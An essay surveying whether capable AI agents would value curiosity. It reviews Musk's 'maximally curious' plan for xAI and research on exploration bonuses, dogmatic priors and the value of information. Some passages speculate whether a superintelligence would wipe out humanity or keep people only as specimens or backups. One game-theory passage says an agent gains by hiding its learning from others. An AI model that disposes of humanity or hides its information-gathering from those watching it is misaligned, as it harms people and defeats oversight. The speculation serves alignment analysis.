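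This does not mean the finished system will be curious. That would require the learner to need a drive, rather than some other source of early experience, and the drive to survive as something the trained agent values. Gwern Branwen's comment in the same discussion gives reasons to doubt the need. He argues that a kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. Engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot cat, and the robots can pool their experience. They can also learn from recordings of people, which already include many mistakes. Such a robot starts with competence that other agents acquired, and some of those agents were curious. A language model trained on human writing is in a similar position. The drive also may not survive, since an exploration bonus used in training need not make the trained agent curious.

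The objection therefore weakens Soares's forecast but not his logical point. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about what a very capable mind would do "once they're smart enough", while the reader is asking about the years before that. An agent could easily have needed a drive to explore when it was incompetent and have no use for one later. Whether it still has that drive depends on its history, which we can't infer from its competence.

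### The hope for a "maximally curious" AI

Some people hope that curiosity would make a superintelligence safe. The best known is Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting (Fortune, 2023). Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes him as saying in the same period that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. So he offered curiosity as the best plan he could think of.

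Musk still holds this view. In February 2026 he explained it to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that took on xAI's mission of understanding the universe would have to be curious and would have to exist, so it would want intelligence to spread and last. It would also want to know what becomes of humanity, which it could not find out if it had wiped humanity out. He spoke of probabilities, not guarantees, and said that trying to give an AI such values is better than not trying. He also thinks that humans will be unable to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and so will only be able to influence its values. In an October 2026 podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) presents in an edited Chinese translation, he again put truth-seeking and curiosity first among the principles of AI safety. He argued that a curious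 system would prize human civilisation as a specimen, and would learn much more from a humanity spread over several planets than from a dead universe.

Musk wants to build curiosity into AI. He does not assume that any intelligent machine will be curious, so he is not making the mistake that Soares set out to correct. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator* quotes him in January 2026 listing eternal curiosity about the deeper truth among Grok's goals.

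The distinction between behaviour and values is still a problem for the plan. When Patel asked how xAI would keep Grok truthful as it became more capable, Musk answered that reality is the best verifier. A rocket with a design mistake blows up, he said, and future training will test an AI's inventions against physics in the same way. But an agent that wants nothing except working rockets would pass this test as well as an agent that loves finding things out. It would investigate just as carefully for as long as it had rockets to build, and it would have no interest in the future of humanity. Patel also worried that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. He pointed out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics, so skill at finding the truth in one field doesn't guarantee good values. Musk replied that people who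 can't escape a system may work within it without believing in it. That may be true of many of them, but it implies that their discoveries did not depend on their politics.

Suppose xAI did produce an AI that valued discovery for its own sake. Soares objects in a footnote that keeping humans around is not the most effective or efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. The AI would be choosing among all the things it could do with the Earth, whereas Musk usually compares humanity with rocks. Nearly everyone will agree with him that humanity is more interesting than rocks. Patel asked him directly whether people, who may be more interesting than rocks, are also more interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into.

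Musk had a better answer to this than the one about rocks. He said that removing humanity would gain the AI a minuscule number of extra robots, all alike, and lose it everything it could have learned from watching humanity develop. This argument is reasonable if the AI already has the resources of many planets, because one more planet of robots adds little and there is only one humanity. It is weaker at the beginning, when the Earth is most of what the AI can reach and people are using a large part of it. Patel also pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot. He allowed that it might keep humans on Earth as well, while the robots got star systems of their own.

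The argument also assumes that the AI will share a human idea of what is interesting. As a social species, people find each other fascinating, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect any instincts an AI has about information to differ from ours. Even an AI that was fascinated by humanity might be satisfied with detailed records, a small population or a simulation. If it wanted to watch real people, it need not want them to be happy, because it could also learn from watching a famine.

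Patel noted that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas instead. In the October interview, he predicted that a superintelligence would probably treat humans similarly, watching from a distance without bothering to rule them. Yet curiosity is only one of the reasons people protect chimpanzees, and curious researchers have also kept them in laboratories. Their treatment depends largely on whether the people in charge care about them. Musk seems to recognise this, because he told Patel that he would also remind Grok to expand human consciousness. That is a separate value from curiosity, and it would provide much of the protection for humans if Grok adopted it.

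On 1 December 2026, Musk gave a different kind of reason for an AI to keep humans. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*, he questioned whether a digital superintelligence would be resilient enough to remain reliable, and suggested that humans, who are hardy in the Earth's environment, could serve as a safeguard if it failed. An AI would not need curiosity to act on this reason. Keeping humans as a backup could serve almost any long-term goal, but only until the AI had a backup it judged more reliable.

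## The view that effective exploration needs a built-in drive

The reader who asked Soares "how do you get there?" raised a problem that engineers face whenever they train an agent from scratch. An agent would need no curiosity if it could calculate the value of information, but no real agent can do the full calculation in a large world. An agent that has never received a reward may also have no evidence that there is anything to look for.

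Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) explain in *BAMDP Shaping* that, to explore perfectly, an agent that doesn't know which world it is in must include its own future learning in its plans. With four actions and two possible observations at every step, there are 8 possible histories after one step and more than a billion after ten. Lidayan and her colleagues note that commonly used learning algorithms don't account for the value of information.

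Those algorithms usually explore by adding randomness to the agent's actions. That is enough in some environments, but Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) observe in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it tends to leave agents stuck where rewards are sparse. Suppose the hospital robot must make 20 correct turns in a row to reach the laboratory, with two choices each time, and is rewarded only when it arrives. Random turns will get it there about once in a million attempts. Until then every attempt scores 0, so the algorithm has no basis for making one turn more common than another. The robot has a strong instrumental reason to find the laboratory, but its training gives it no way to discover this except by chance.

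### Exploration bonuses

The usual remedy is an exploration bonus. Caron and his colleagues give the general form:

total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

The weight η sets how much the bonus counts, and engineers can reduce it as training proceeds. η was 0.1 for the language model that earned extra reward for unusual searches.

A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent repeats something. One common version is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this situation. The first time earns 1, the fourth earns 1/2 and the hundredth earns 1/10. An agent that sees through a camera rarely gets exactly the same image twice, so engineers replace the count with an estimate of how familiar the image is.

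With a prediction-error bonus, the agent also trains a model to predict its next observation, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. When the hospital robot opens a linen cupboard for the first time, it predicts the contents badly and earns a large bonus. By the tenth cupboard, it predicts sheets and earns almost no bonus.

With either bonus, the robot can learn something before its first delivery. Going down a new corridor scores more than circling the lobby, so training makes the robot do it more often, and its range gradually grows until it finds the laboratory. Lidayan and colleagues see these bonuses as stand-ins for the value of information, which the algorithm leaves out. A count bonus can be a surprisingly good stand-in. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, 2010) cite a 2009 proof by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng that an agent with a simple count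 bonus catches up with an ideal planner in polynomial time, meaning that the time required does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard test of such bonuses. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple and has to climb ladders, jump gaps and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. Random button presses almost never reach the key, and most mistakes send the explorer back to the start.

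Researchers tried several bonuses on games like this one, including estimated counts in 2016 and random network distillation in 2018. Random network distillation trains one neural network to imitate another whose outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The imitation is poor on unfamiliar screens, so its error measures novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that an agent with a bonus for improving its predictions earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while agents with other bonuses needed more than 40 million.

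More recently, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, separated the search for novelty from the training of the agent. They argue that it is wasteful to train a policy to pursue a bonus that keeps changing as the agent learns. Their program instead runs many copies of the game and presses buttons at random for a few steps in each. It then restarts any copy in which the explorer has died, using the surviving position with the highest score or, if several are tied, the one among them with the least familiar screen.

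The program found high-scoring runs in about a tenth of the game steps that standard bonus methods needed. A second stage trained an agent by starting it near the end of a successful run and moving the starting point back as the agent improved. Among methods that use no special knowledge of the game, the trained agents set records on *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other hard games.

Novelty still matters here, because ties are common when points are rare. But it guides a search program that finishes before the agent learns to play, so the agent benefits from exploration it did not do, much like Branwen's robot cats. This weakens the case for giving the agent itself a drive, at least where engineers have a good simulator. The search depends on returning the game to saved positions, and a real setting such as a hospital can't be returned to an earlier state.

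### Rewards for a limited agent

A more general argument for a drive comes from asking which reward an agent should have. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward an agent pursues from the standard by which something outside it judges the result. For a designer the standard might be deliveries, and for evolution it is reproductive success. Given an agent with a particular way of learning and a range of worlds it might live in, the *optimal reward* is the one that leads this agent to do best by the outside standard:

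r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen world, F is the outside score for that history, and E averages over worlds and histories. The optimal reward may differ from F because an agent that tries to maximise F directly may be bad at it.

The same researchers and Jonathan Sorg tested this with a simulated bird. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes the experiment. The bird lives for 10,000 steps on a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The outside standard is the number of worms the bird eats.

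The bird builds a model of how its actions change what it observes, and at every step it plans the best course according to that model. Its weakness is that it treats its current observation as all the relevant information, so it ignores which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

The researchers searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for variety. The variety reward was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. It was 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and close to 1 for an action it had not taken for a long time. They averaged the results over 200 simulated lives.

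| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on variety | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that pursued only worms ate about one in its life. Its faulty model led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. Moving at random worked much better, and a strong preference for variety worked better still because it sent the bird round the corridors systematically. The bird also had to keep exploring throughout its life, since every meal made its knowledge of the worm's location out of date.

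Sorg and colleagues show that the variety reward helps because the bird is limited. In runs of 200,000 steps on the same grid, they compared the bird with an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked and planned accordingly. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step with no variety reward. The limited bird ate 0.075 with the best reward they found for it, so the drive brought it to about 65% of what the agent with memory achieved.

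In another experiment, Sorg and his colleagues let the bird see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching a worm never required looking more than eight steps ahead. A bird that could plan that far gained nothing from the variety reward, and neither did one that could not plan at all, because it moved at random regardless of its reward. Birds with limits between these extremes benefited greatly, in some cases at least as much as they would have from planning two steps further.

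These results are compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a very capable agent would have no use for such a drive. Singh and his colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels making a similar point about humans. A person who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting descendants and nothing else. People don't understand it that well, so they leave more descendants if evolution has also made them want food and sex.

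But every agent in a large world has some limits, so the argument for a drive applies to more than simulated birds. A drive is not necessarily the best remedy for those limits, since a memory of three corridors would have helped this bird more than its preference for variety did.

### How a world can select for curiosity

A world that makes exploration useful therefore gives a capable agent an instrumental reason to explore, and gives a designer a reason to build agents that value exploration for its own sake. Evolution can also produce such agents. The bird's preference for variety is useful by the outside standard because it leads to worms, but the bird values variety for its own sake.

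A second experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why an individual agent might not be able to work out on its own the instrumental reason to explore. Its agents lived for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes, which contained food only during the second half of their lives. The best reward function the researchers found gave a hungry agent −0.01 instead of −0.05 when a box was half open. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food arrived, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them.

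An agent could not have learned from its first 10,000 steps that boxes would later matter. The search for a good reward could account for their later value because it compared many complete lives. A designer could instead have given the agent a prior that boxes would eventually contain food, and an agent able to plan that far ahead would then have practised opening them for instrumental reasons. For a simple learner that cannot use such a prior, a built-in liking for opening boxes leads to the same practice.

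The experiment is weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and kept the best, and their agents were built to pursue whatever reward they received. Most neural network training keeps the reward fixed and changes the policy. Such training might select for a habit of exploring, or for skill at judging when to explore, without making the agent value exploration. The experiment shows that selection can favour intrinsic curiosity, but not how often it does.

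### Different drives for different worlds

Someone who wants to build in a drive must also decide what it should aim at. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents in randomly generated mazes of 100 locations. Each agent pursued one of six intrinsic rewards, of which four are the most familiar:

- Novelty rewards visits to locations the agent has seldom visited.
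- Surprise rewards outcomes that the agent thought unlikely.
- Information gain rewards outcomes that change the agent's model of the maze.
- Empowerment rewards being where the agent's actions have many different, predictable effects.

The ranking of the agents depended on the maze. Some mazes had a room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave. Novelty-seekers discovered locations fastest there, because agents seeking surprise or information tried every action, and many actions led back to the trap. Trying every action helped in a maze with many branches, where novelty-seekers missed side passages. Empowerment-seekers explored badly in every maze, since they had no evidence that unfamiliar places would give them any control.

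Across 135 types of maze, information gain was best for finding every location and learning an accurate map, and novelty was best for visiting all locations evenly. An equal mixture of the two was close to the best on all three measures.

Gruaz and his colleagues then added an external reward. Information-seekers did best when the reward was there from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told its location. Novelty-seekers did best when it appeared without notice, because they were still checking everywhere. The structure of a world therefore affects which drive is useful, as well as how much exploration is. But these simulations compare drives with each other and with random movement, so they don't show that an agent planning by the value of information would have done worse.

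Exploration can also be dangerous. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents on a grid with lava, which killed them, and ice, which made them slide unpredictably. The information-seeking agent discovered the most but often died because it kept testing the ice and sliding into the lava. The empowerment-seeking agent stayed safely where it started. An agent that pursued the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and learned to avoid places it couldn't control, so it made more discoveries per death.

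### The noisy television

Gruaz and colleagues simulated surprise-seeking agents in mazes where one room moved them about at random, and the agents ended up spending much of their time in that room. This is a case of the *noisy-television problem*, in which an agent's drive keeps drawing it to a source of randomness from which it can learn nothing. Suppose an agent that gets a bonus for prediction errors finds a television that changes channels at random. It can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps earning the bonus and has little reason to leave.

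The problem arises because experience can reduce uncertainty that comes from a lack of evidence, but not uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world. After a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the next toss is as hard to predict as ever, but the agent will learn almost nothing about the coin from it. The agent still gets the full surprise bonus for that toss, but almost no information-gain bonus. Caron and colleagues prove that the information-gain bonuses they study shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment works.

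In practice the agent must estimate its information gain, and the estimate can be wrong. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested an agent that learned its own model of a grid from images. In a harmless grid with walls that moved at random, the information-seeking version fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal, because it estimated that it could still learn from their random movement.

Another remedy limits the total bonus that an agent can collect. Lidayan and colleagues give the agent's history so far a score φ, such as the number of different places it has visited, and pay a bonus for changes in that score:

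bonus at step t = γ φ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

Here h_t is the history up to step t, and γ, slightly below 1, is the agent's discount factor for later rewards. They prove that if φ never falls and has an upper limit, learning cannot settle on a policy that collects bonuses at the expense of the real task.

But a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged does little for an agent that can never find or follow that policy. Singh and colleagues made this objection to an earlier type of bonus with the same aim. Their bird needed a permanent change in its behaviour because its memory would never improve. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a temporary drive that cannot distort the agent's final behaviour and a permanent one that compensates for a limitation the agent cannot overcome.

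### The alarm that curious agents do not check

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) presents simple cases in which agents that perfectly maximise a curiosity reward still explore badly. In the main example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display on but doesn't reveal this. In either mode, the agent will notice the alarm if it rings.

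The display shows a digit, which the agent controls with buttons, and a colour, which the machine picks at random. The agent already knows the rule that governs the display, so it has nothing to learn by watching. An agent that inspected could produce an equally good record of the display by following the rule and tossing a coin for the colours, but an agent that played could not produce the answer about the alarm, because the alarm may still ring after any length of silence. Viteri and his colleagues therefore count inspection as strictly better exploration.

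Several common curiosity rewards nevertheless favour play:

- With a count-based bonus, the agent earns more from the varied display than from a blank one. If it is maximising its total over 64 steps or more, every best policy skips the inspection.
- With a surprise reward, the first observation is worth the same in either mode, because each mode has four equally likely results. After that, the random colours keep paying in play mode, so the agent skips the inspection however much or little it discounts later rewards.
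- With an empowerment reward, the agent values its control over the digit, which it would lose by inspecting.

The agent can make these choices without misjudging anything. It knows that the colours are random and that inspection would answer the question, but it gets more reward by playing.

Information gain avoids the failure under most conditions. The colours do not change the agent's beliefs about the alarm, so they bring no reward. An agent that maximises information gain will inspect if it sums its rewards over any finite period, or if it discounts later rewards at any rate. The same is true of *Brier gain*, which rewards the squared changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible worlds.

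The exception is an agent that adds up its rewards forever without discounting. In the example, the agent initially gives probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to its ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second and so on. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that skipped the inspection gives a later ring a probability of only 1 in 1,025. Over an endless future, it expects to gain the same two bits of information as an agent that inspected, so it has no preference between the modes. However, Viteri and his colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, undiscounted information gain and Brier gain always give strictly better exploration a higher score.

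Some rewards for changing one's beliefs are less reliable. Suppose an agent can learn four yes-or-no facts at once, or only three of them one at a time, and its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities it assigns to the 16 possible combinations of answers. If the combinations are equally likely at first, learning all four facts at once earns 1.875, while learning three one at a time earns 1 per step, for a total of 3. The agent will choose to learn three facts instead of four because it earns more by changing its beliefs more often.

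These proofs concern agents that maximise their reward exactly, so a trained agent might inspect the alarm by luck or fail to inspect it for some other reason. The proofs also measure exploration by the evidence it yields, regardless of what that evidence is for. An agent that has to plan an evacuation needs to know whether the alarm will ever ring, but an agent that only dusts the machine does not.

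Even a perfect information-gain reward can therefore lead to useless exploration. When the courier earned 6 on the known road and would have earned either 5 or 0 on the other, finding out which could not help it. Driving the second road would reveal the answer but earn the courier 3.5 less on average. An information-gain bonus worth more than 3.5 would make the courier take that road anyway.

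## The view that the world often gives no reason to explore

A courier that earns 6 on its usual road gains nothing by finding out what another road pays if that road pays 5 at most. Gwern Branwen thinks many agents are in this position, for various reasons. In his comment under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he says that curiosity emerges only from particular combinations of agent and environment.

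Branwen argues that curiosity is useful, and emerges, only if several conditions hold. The environment must contain something new that the agent can learn but that nobody could have built into the agent beforehand. The agent must be able to turn that knowledge into reward. Plants can't, and Branwen remarks that they are never curious. The agent must also remember what it found and live long enough for the knowledge to make up for the effort of learning it.

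The value of exploring to the courier depends on novelty as well as on use, time and memory. Exploration is useless in a world that is too stable or too changeable. Suppose the courier's makers train it in many towns, and the second road is good in every one. Training will produce a courier that always takes the second road and never needs to find anything out. If the road is good in half the towns, no fixed choice works everywhere, so the courier has to investigate each new town. If the road changes at random every morning, investigating is useless again. Experimenters can check these predictions about what training favours by removing one condition at a time.

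### Knowledge from other agents

Even when the world holds much that is worth learning, an individual agent may have little reason to explore if others explore and share what they find. If 1,000 couriers share their records, one can try the second road and the other 999 can learn from that trip without trying it themselves.

Branwen adds that the best way for such a fleet to explore may look like the opposite of curiosity. In posterior sampling, each agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts as if it were certainly true. One courier would take the second road as though it knew the road was good, while another would always take the known road. Branwen compares these agents to "closed-minded fanatics" from whose successes and failures the others learn. Someone watching a single courier would not see it seeking information, even though the fleet was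 learning quickly.

The other agents can also be people, since a network can learn from recordings of their mistakes. Inherited knowledge works best for facts that stay the same from place to place. Branwen accepts that each of his robot cats would have to adjust to the small peculiarities of its new body, but he expects this to take only seconds or minutes because training in many varied simulations would have taught the network to adapt. A hospital robot could arrive with a good idea of how hospitals arrange their floors and still have to discover which doors are locked today. Somebody still has to explore when agents share knowledge, but it need not be any particular agent, so exploration is a poor thing to look for in any one of them.

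### A prior that nothing corrects

The courier gave the second road an even chance of being good. Suppose instead that it gives it a probability q. If it tries the road on the first of n trips, it expects 10q on that trip and 6 + 4q on each of the others, so trying the road beats the known road's 6n only if

q(4n + 6) > 6

For testing to be worthwhile, q has to be above about 0.13 for ten trips and above about 0.015 for a hundred. A longer series makes the courier willing to test less likely possibilities, but for any fixed number of trips, some probabilities are too low to justify a test.

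Suppose the road is in fact good, but a courier with ten trips gives it only a 5% chance. It expects to lose 3.7 overall by trying the road, so it stays on the known one. The courier earns 6 there on each trip, as it expected, and sees nothing that would raise the 5%. It gives up 4 on every trip without finding out. A courier with the opposite mistake, 95% confidence in a road that is really bad, tries the road once, earns nothing and corrects its belief. Excessive pessimism about an untried option therefore lasts much longer than excessive optimism. The pessimistic courier would still pay up to 2 for an accurate map, so it has a reason to look at cheap evidence about the road even though it has no reason to drive it.

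*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a badly chosen prior can stop even an open-minded agent from ever exploring. The agent is AIXI, an idealised one that no real computer could run. It is open-minded in that its prior gives some probability to every environment in a vast class of computable ones. It chooses the actions that maximise its expected reward, counting distant rewards for less.

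To build such a prior, Leike and Hutter take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow. They then describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but never gives reward again once the agent breaks it. The prior gives this environment a very high probability. Because the environment looks normal until the agent disobeys, obeying the rule produces no evidence against the threat, and the agent's belief in it never weakens.

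If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the prior gives a total probability of only ε/(1 + ε) to everything except the threat, breaking the rule is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly less than ε. AIXI will therefore obey as long as it expects an average reward above ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure of the punishment and will keep obeying for an average reward of just over 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. An agent with such a prior that is choosing between slot machines can get stuck on any machine whose average payout is above zero.

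A very short horizon can remove the problem. In a task that rewards correct predictions, AIXI succeeds if it considers only the next step, because a threat about what happens later then doesn't affect its choices. This is unusual, since short horizons normally discourage exploration.

Leike and Hutter chose these priors to cause failure, and they recommend treating them as unnatural. Their result does not show that real agents typically expect eternal punishment with 99% probability. But they know of no satisfactory test for whether a prior is natural, and the construction works against Bayesian learners in general if we can set their initial probabilities freely. They mention one important exception. If an agent can always get from any state to any other, its effective horizon grows without limit, and it plans perfectly from its prior, it eventually acts as well as possible.

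They also suggest remedying the others by adding an exploration component. This is a good argument for a built-in drive, since a liking for new roads would send the pessimistic courier down the second one.

### Roads with no way back

A liking for new roads is less helpful if a bad road can wreck the courier, so that it never makes another trip. If the second road is equally likely to be good or bad, trying it gives the courier half a chance of getting 10 on every trip and half a chance of getting nothing at all. Over n trips, the courier can expect 5n from trying the road and 6n from staying on the known one, so staying is better however many trips there are. Trying the road would be better only if it had more than a 60% chance of being good. A long future was a reason to explore when the courier could survive a bad road, but here exploring puts that whole future at risk.

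The cliff makes a map much more valuable. With ten trips and no cliff, the courier can expect 80 with a map and 77 by trying the road itself, so the map is worth only 3. With the cliff, its best option without a map is the known road, which earns 60, so the map is worth 20, or 2n for n trips. Danger therefore gives the courier less reason to try the road and more reason to observe it safely. An observer who measured exploration by how many roads the courier tried would wrongly conclude that danger had made it less interested in information, when the map is now worth nearly seven times as much to it.

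An *asymptotically optimal* agent is guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually act as well as possible from wherever it then finds itself. Such an agent must explore whether or not the world gives it a reason to. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if no course of action brings almost perfect reward forever, the agent will with probability 1 end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent is one that has lost any recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction.

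To meet the guarantee, the agent can never give up on any action, even one that might destroy it, because no amount of experience can rule out the possibility that one more attempt would bring perfect reward forever. If each attempt at something dangerous carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000.

One agent the theorem covers is BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to gain enough information. Leike and Hutter offer it as an example of their remedy for a bad prior, but they had already observed that it takes exploratory actions even when, by its own estimate, they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. So an agent can fail to learn because it is too sure of its prior, or ruin itself by exploring, and no exploration rule avoids both failures in every world.

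The theorem shows that an agent is doomed if it has an unlimited future and can leave nothing permanently untried. A sensible agent can explore without trying everything, so the theorem need not apply to it. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

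Cohen and colleagues also show how an agent that plans by its own probabilities can start exploring and then stop, even without any danger. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises its expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will always give 0. Another attempt would then lower its expected reward to 0.455 at most, so it should stop trying the action, even though it is still not certain.

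For dangerous worlds, they propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to gain more information. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. Its safety depends on the mentor knowing to avoid disastrous actions, such as driving off a cliff.

A fleet can handle danger differently, by risking one of its members. Suppose two couriers share their records and care only about their combined earnings. If one tries the dangerous road on the first of ten trips, its own expected earnings fall from 60 to 50. The other stays on the known road for that trip and switches if the result is good, which raises its expected earnings from 60 to 78. The trial therefore raises the pair's expected earnings by 8, although it would not be worthwhile for a courier working alone.

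### When free information does harm

Maps have been welcome so far because, by Good's theorem, free information can't lower an agent's expected payoff. The most ordinary exception is information that isn't free. Good's own statement of the principle includes a proviso about the cost of collecting and using evidence, which Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. To use Neth's example from *Rational Aversion to Information*, nobody has to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner.

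Good's proof requires an agent to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that a rational agent should not be certain of this, since it might, for instance, suffer brain damage. The passing driver's tip, which is right 80% of the time, raises the courier's expected earnings from 6 to 7 if the courier follows it correctly. If the courier misunderstood the tip, it would use the second road after bad news and avoid it after good news, earning 4 on average. If it thinks the chance of misunderstanding is more than one in three, it should refuse to listen, even if it would in fact have understood the tip, because it has to decide on its own estimate of the risk.

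A more interesting exception involves other people. A used-car dealer knows which cars are bad, and customers, knowing this, may refuse to buy for fear of paying a good car's price for a bad one. Wheeler notes that warranties can solve this by protecting the customer, but that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also work.

He gives a precise version using a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne. The first player can take a safe payoff of 1 or trust the second player, and gets 2 from trusting if the second player cooperates and 0 otherwise. The second player can cooperate or choose one of two gambles, and a coin toss decides which gamble is the good one. If the first player trusts, the second player gets 2 from cooperating, 3 from the good gamble and 0 from the bad one.

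If neither player knows the result of the toss, a gamble is worth only 1.5 on average, so the second player cooperates, the first player trusts, and both get 2. If the second player sees the coin and the first player knows this, the second player would always take the good gamble, so the first player takes the safe 1 instead of trusting. The second player then earns at most 1.5. It would have done better to refuse the information, even though it was free, accurate and relevant.

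Looking hurts the second player only because the first player knows about it. If the second player could look in secret, the first player would still trust it, and the second player would earn 3 instead of 2. The game therefore gives the second player a reason to hide its learning rather than to remain ignorant.

Games in which more information can hurt a player are not rare. In some, a player who moves second does worse if they have seen the first player's move. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) proves that, in general, a small increase in information can hurt a player in every game, unless there are restrictions on how the game may change. In experimental auctions that Jamison and Karlan ran for *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, bidders who did not know each other's valuations made more profit than bidders who did. An agent working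 among others may therefore have to consider who will notice that it has gathered information.

The last exception is an agent that cares about risk in a way that expected utility theory does not allow. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, shows that such an agent can have good practical reasons to decide without gathering more evidence. Evidence is sometimes misleading, and for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the possible benefit of more evidence may not outweigh that risk.

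*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) gives an example with 100 equally likely tickets. The agent can choose between $1,000 for certain and a gamble that pays as follows.

| Ticket drawn | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12–100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

On average the gamble pays $1,090, so an agent that simply maximises expected money will take it. Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. If the weight is the square of the probability, the gamble is worth

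0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

The agent therefore prefers the safe $1,000. Suppose someone offers to tell it, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the gamble offers ten chances in eleven of $2,000, which is worth about $1,653 under the agent's rule, so the agent will switch to the gamble. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Hearing the news therefore amounts to taking the gamble, which the agent values at less than $1,000, so it should decline the offer and would even pay a few dollars not to hear.

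The example assumes that the agent can't commit to keeping the safe option whatever it hears. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that an agent which can stick to such plans has no reason to avoid free evidence. Some philosophers treat the aversion to evidence as a defect in Buchak's rule. That dispute is about how an agent ought to choose, so it doesn't settle how a trained system will choose. If training left a system with this attitude to risk and no way to commit to a plan, it would sometimes have no reason to look, or even a reason not to.

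### How much these cases concede

Bostrom anticipated many of these cases when he proposed the instrumental convergence thesis. He said that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge or intelligence of its own. Storing knowledge also uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent may also value ignorance of certain facts for its own sake, like a reader who avoids learning the villain's name before starting a crime novel. It may also benefit from ignorance when making a commitment, sending a signal or satisfying others who have preferences about what it knows.

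Bostrom also thinks the value of better reasoning depends on an agent's goals and situation. An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability can be offered a series of bets that is sure to lose it money. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or never bets, has little reason to spend effort on making its beliefs consistent. But Bostrom thinks an agent with unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence would value improving its mind very highly.

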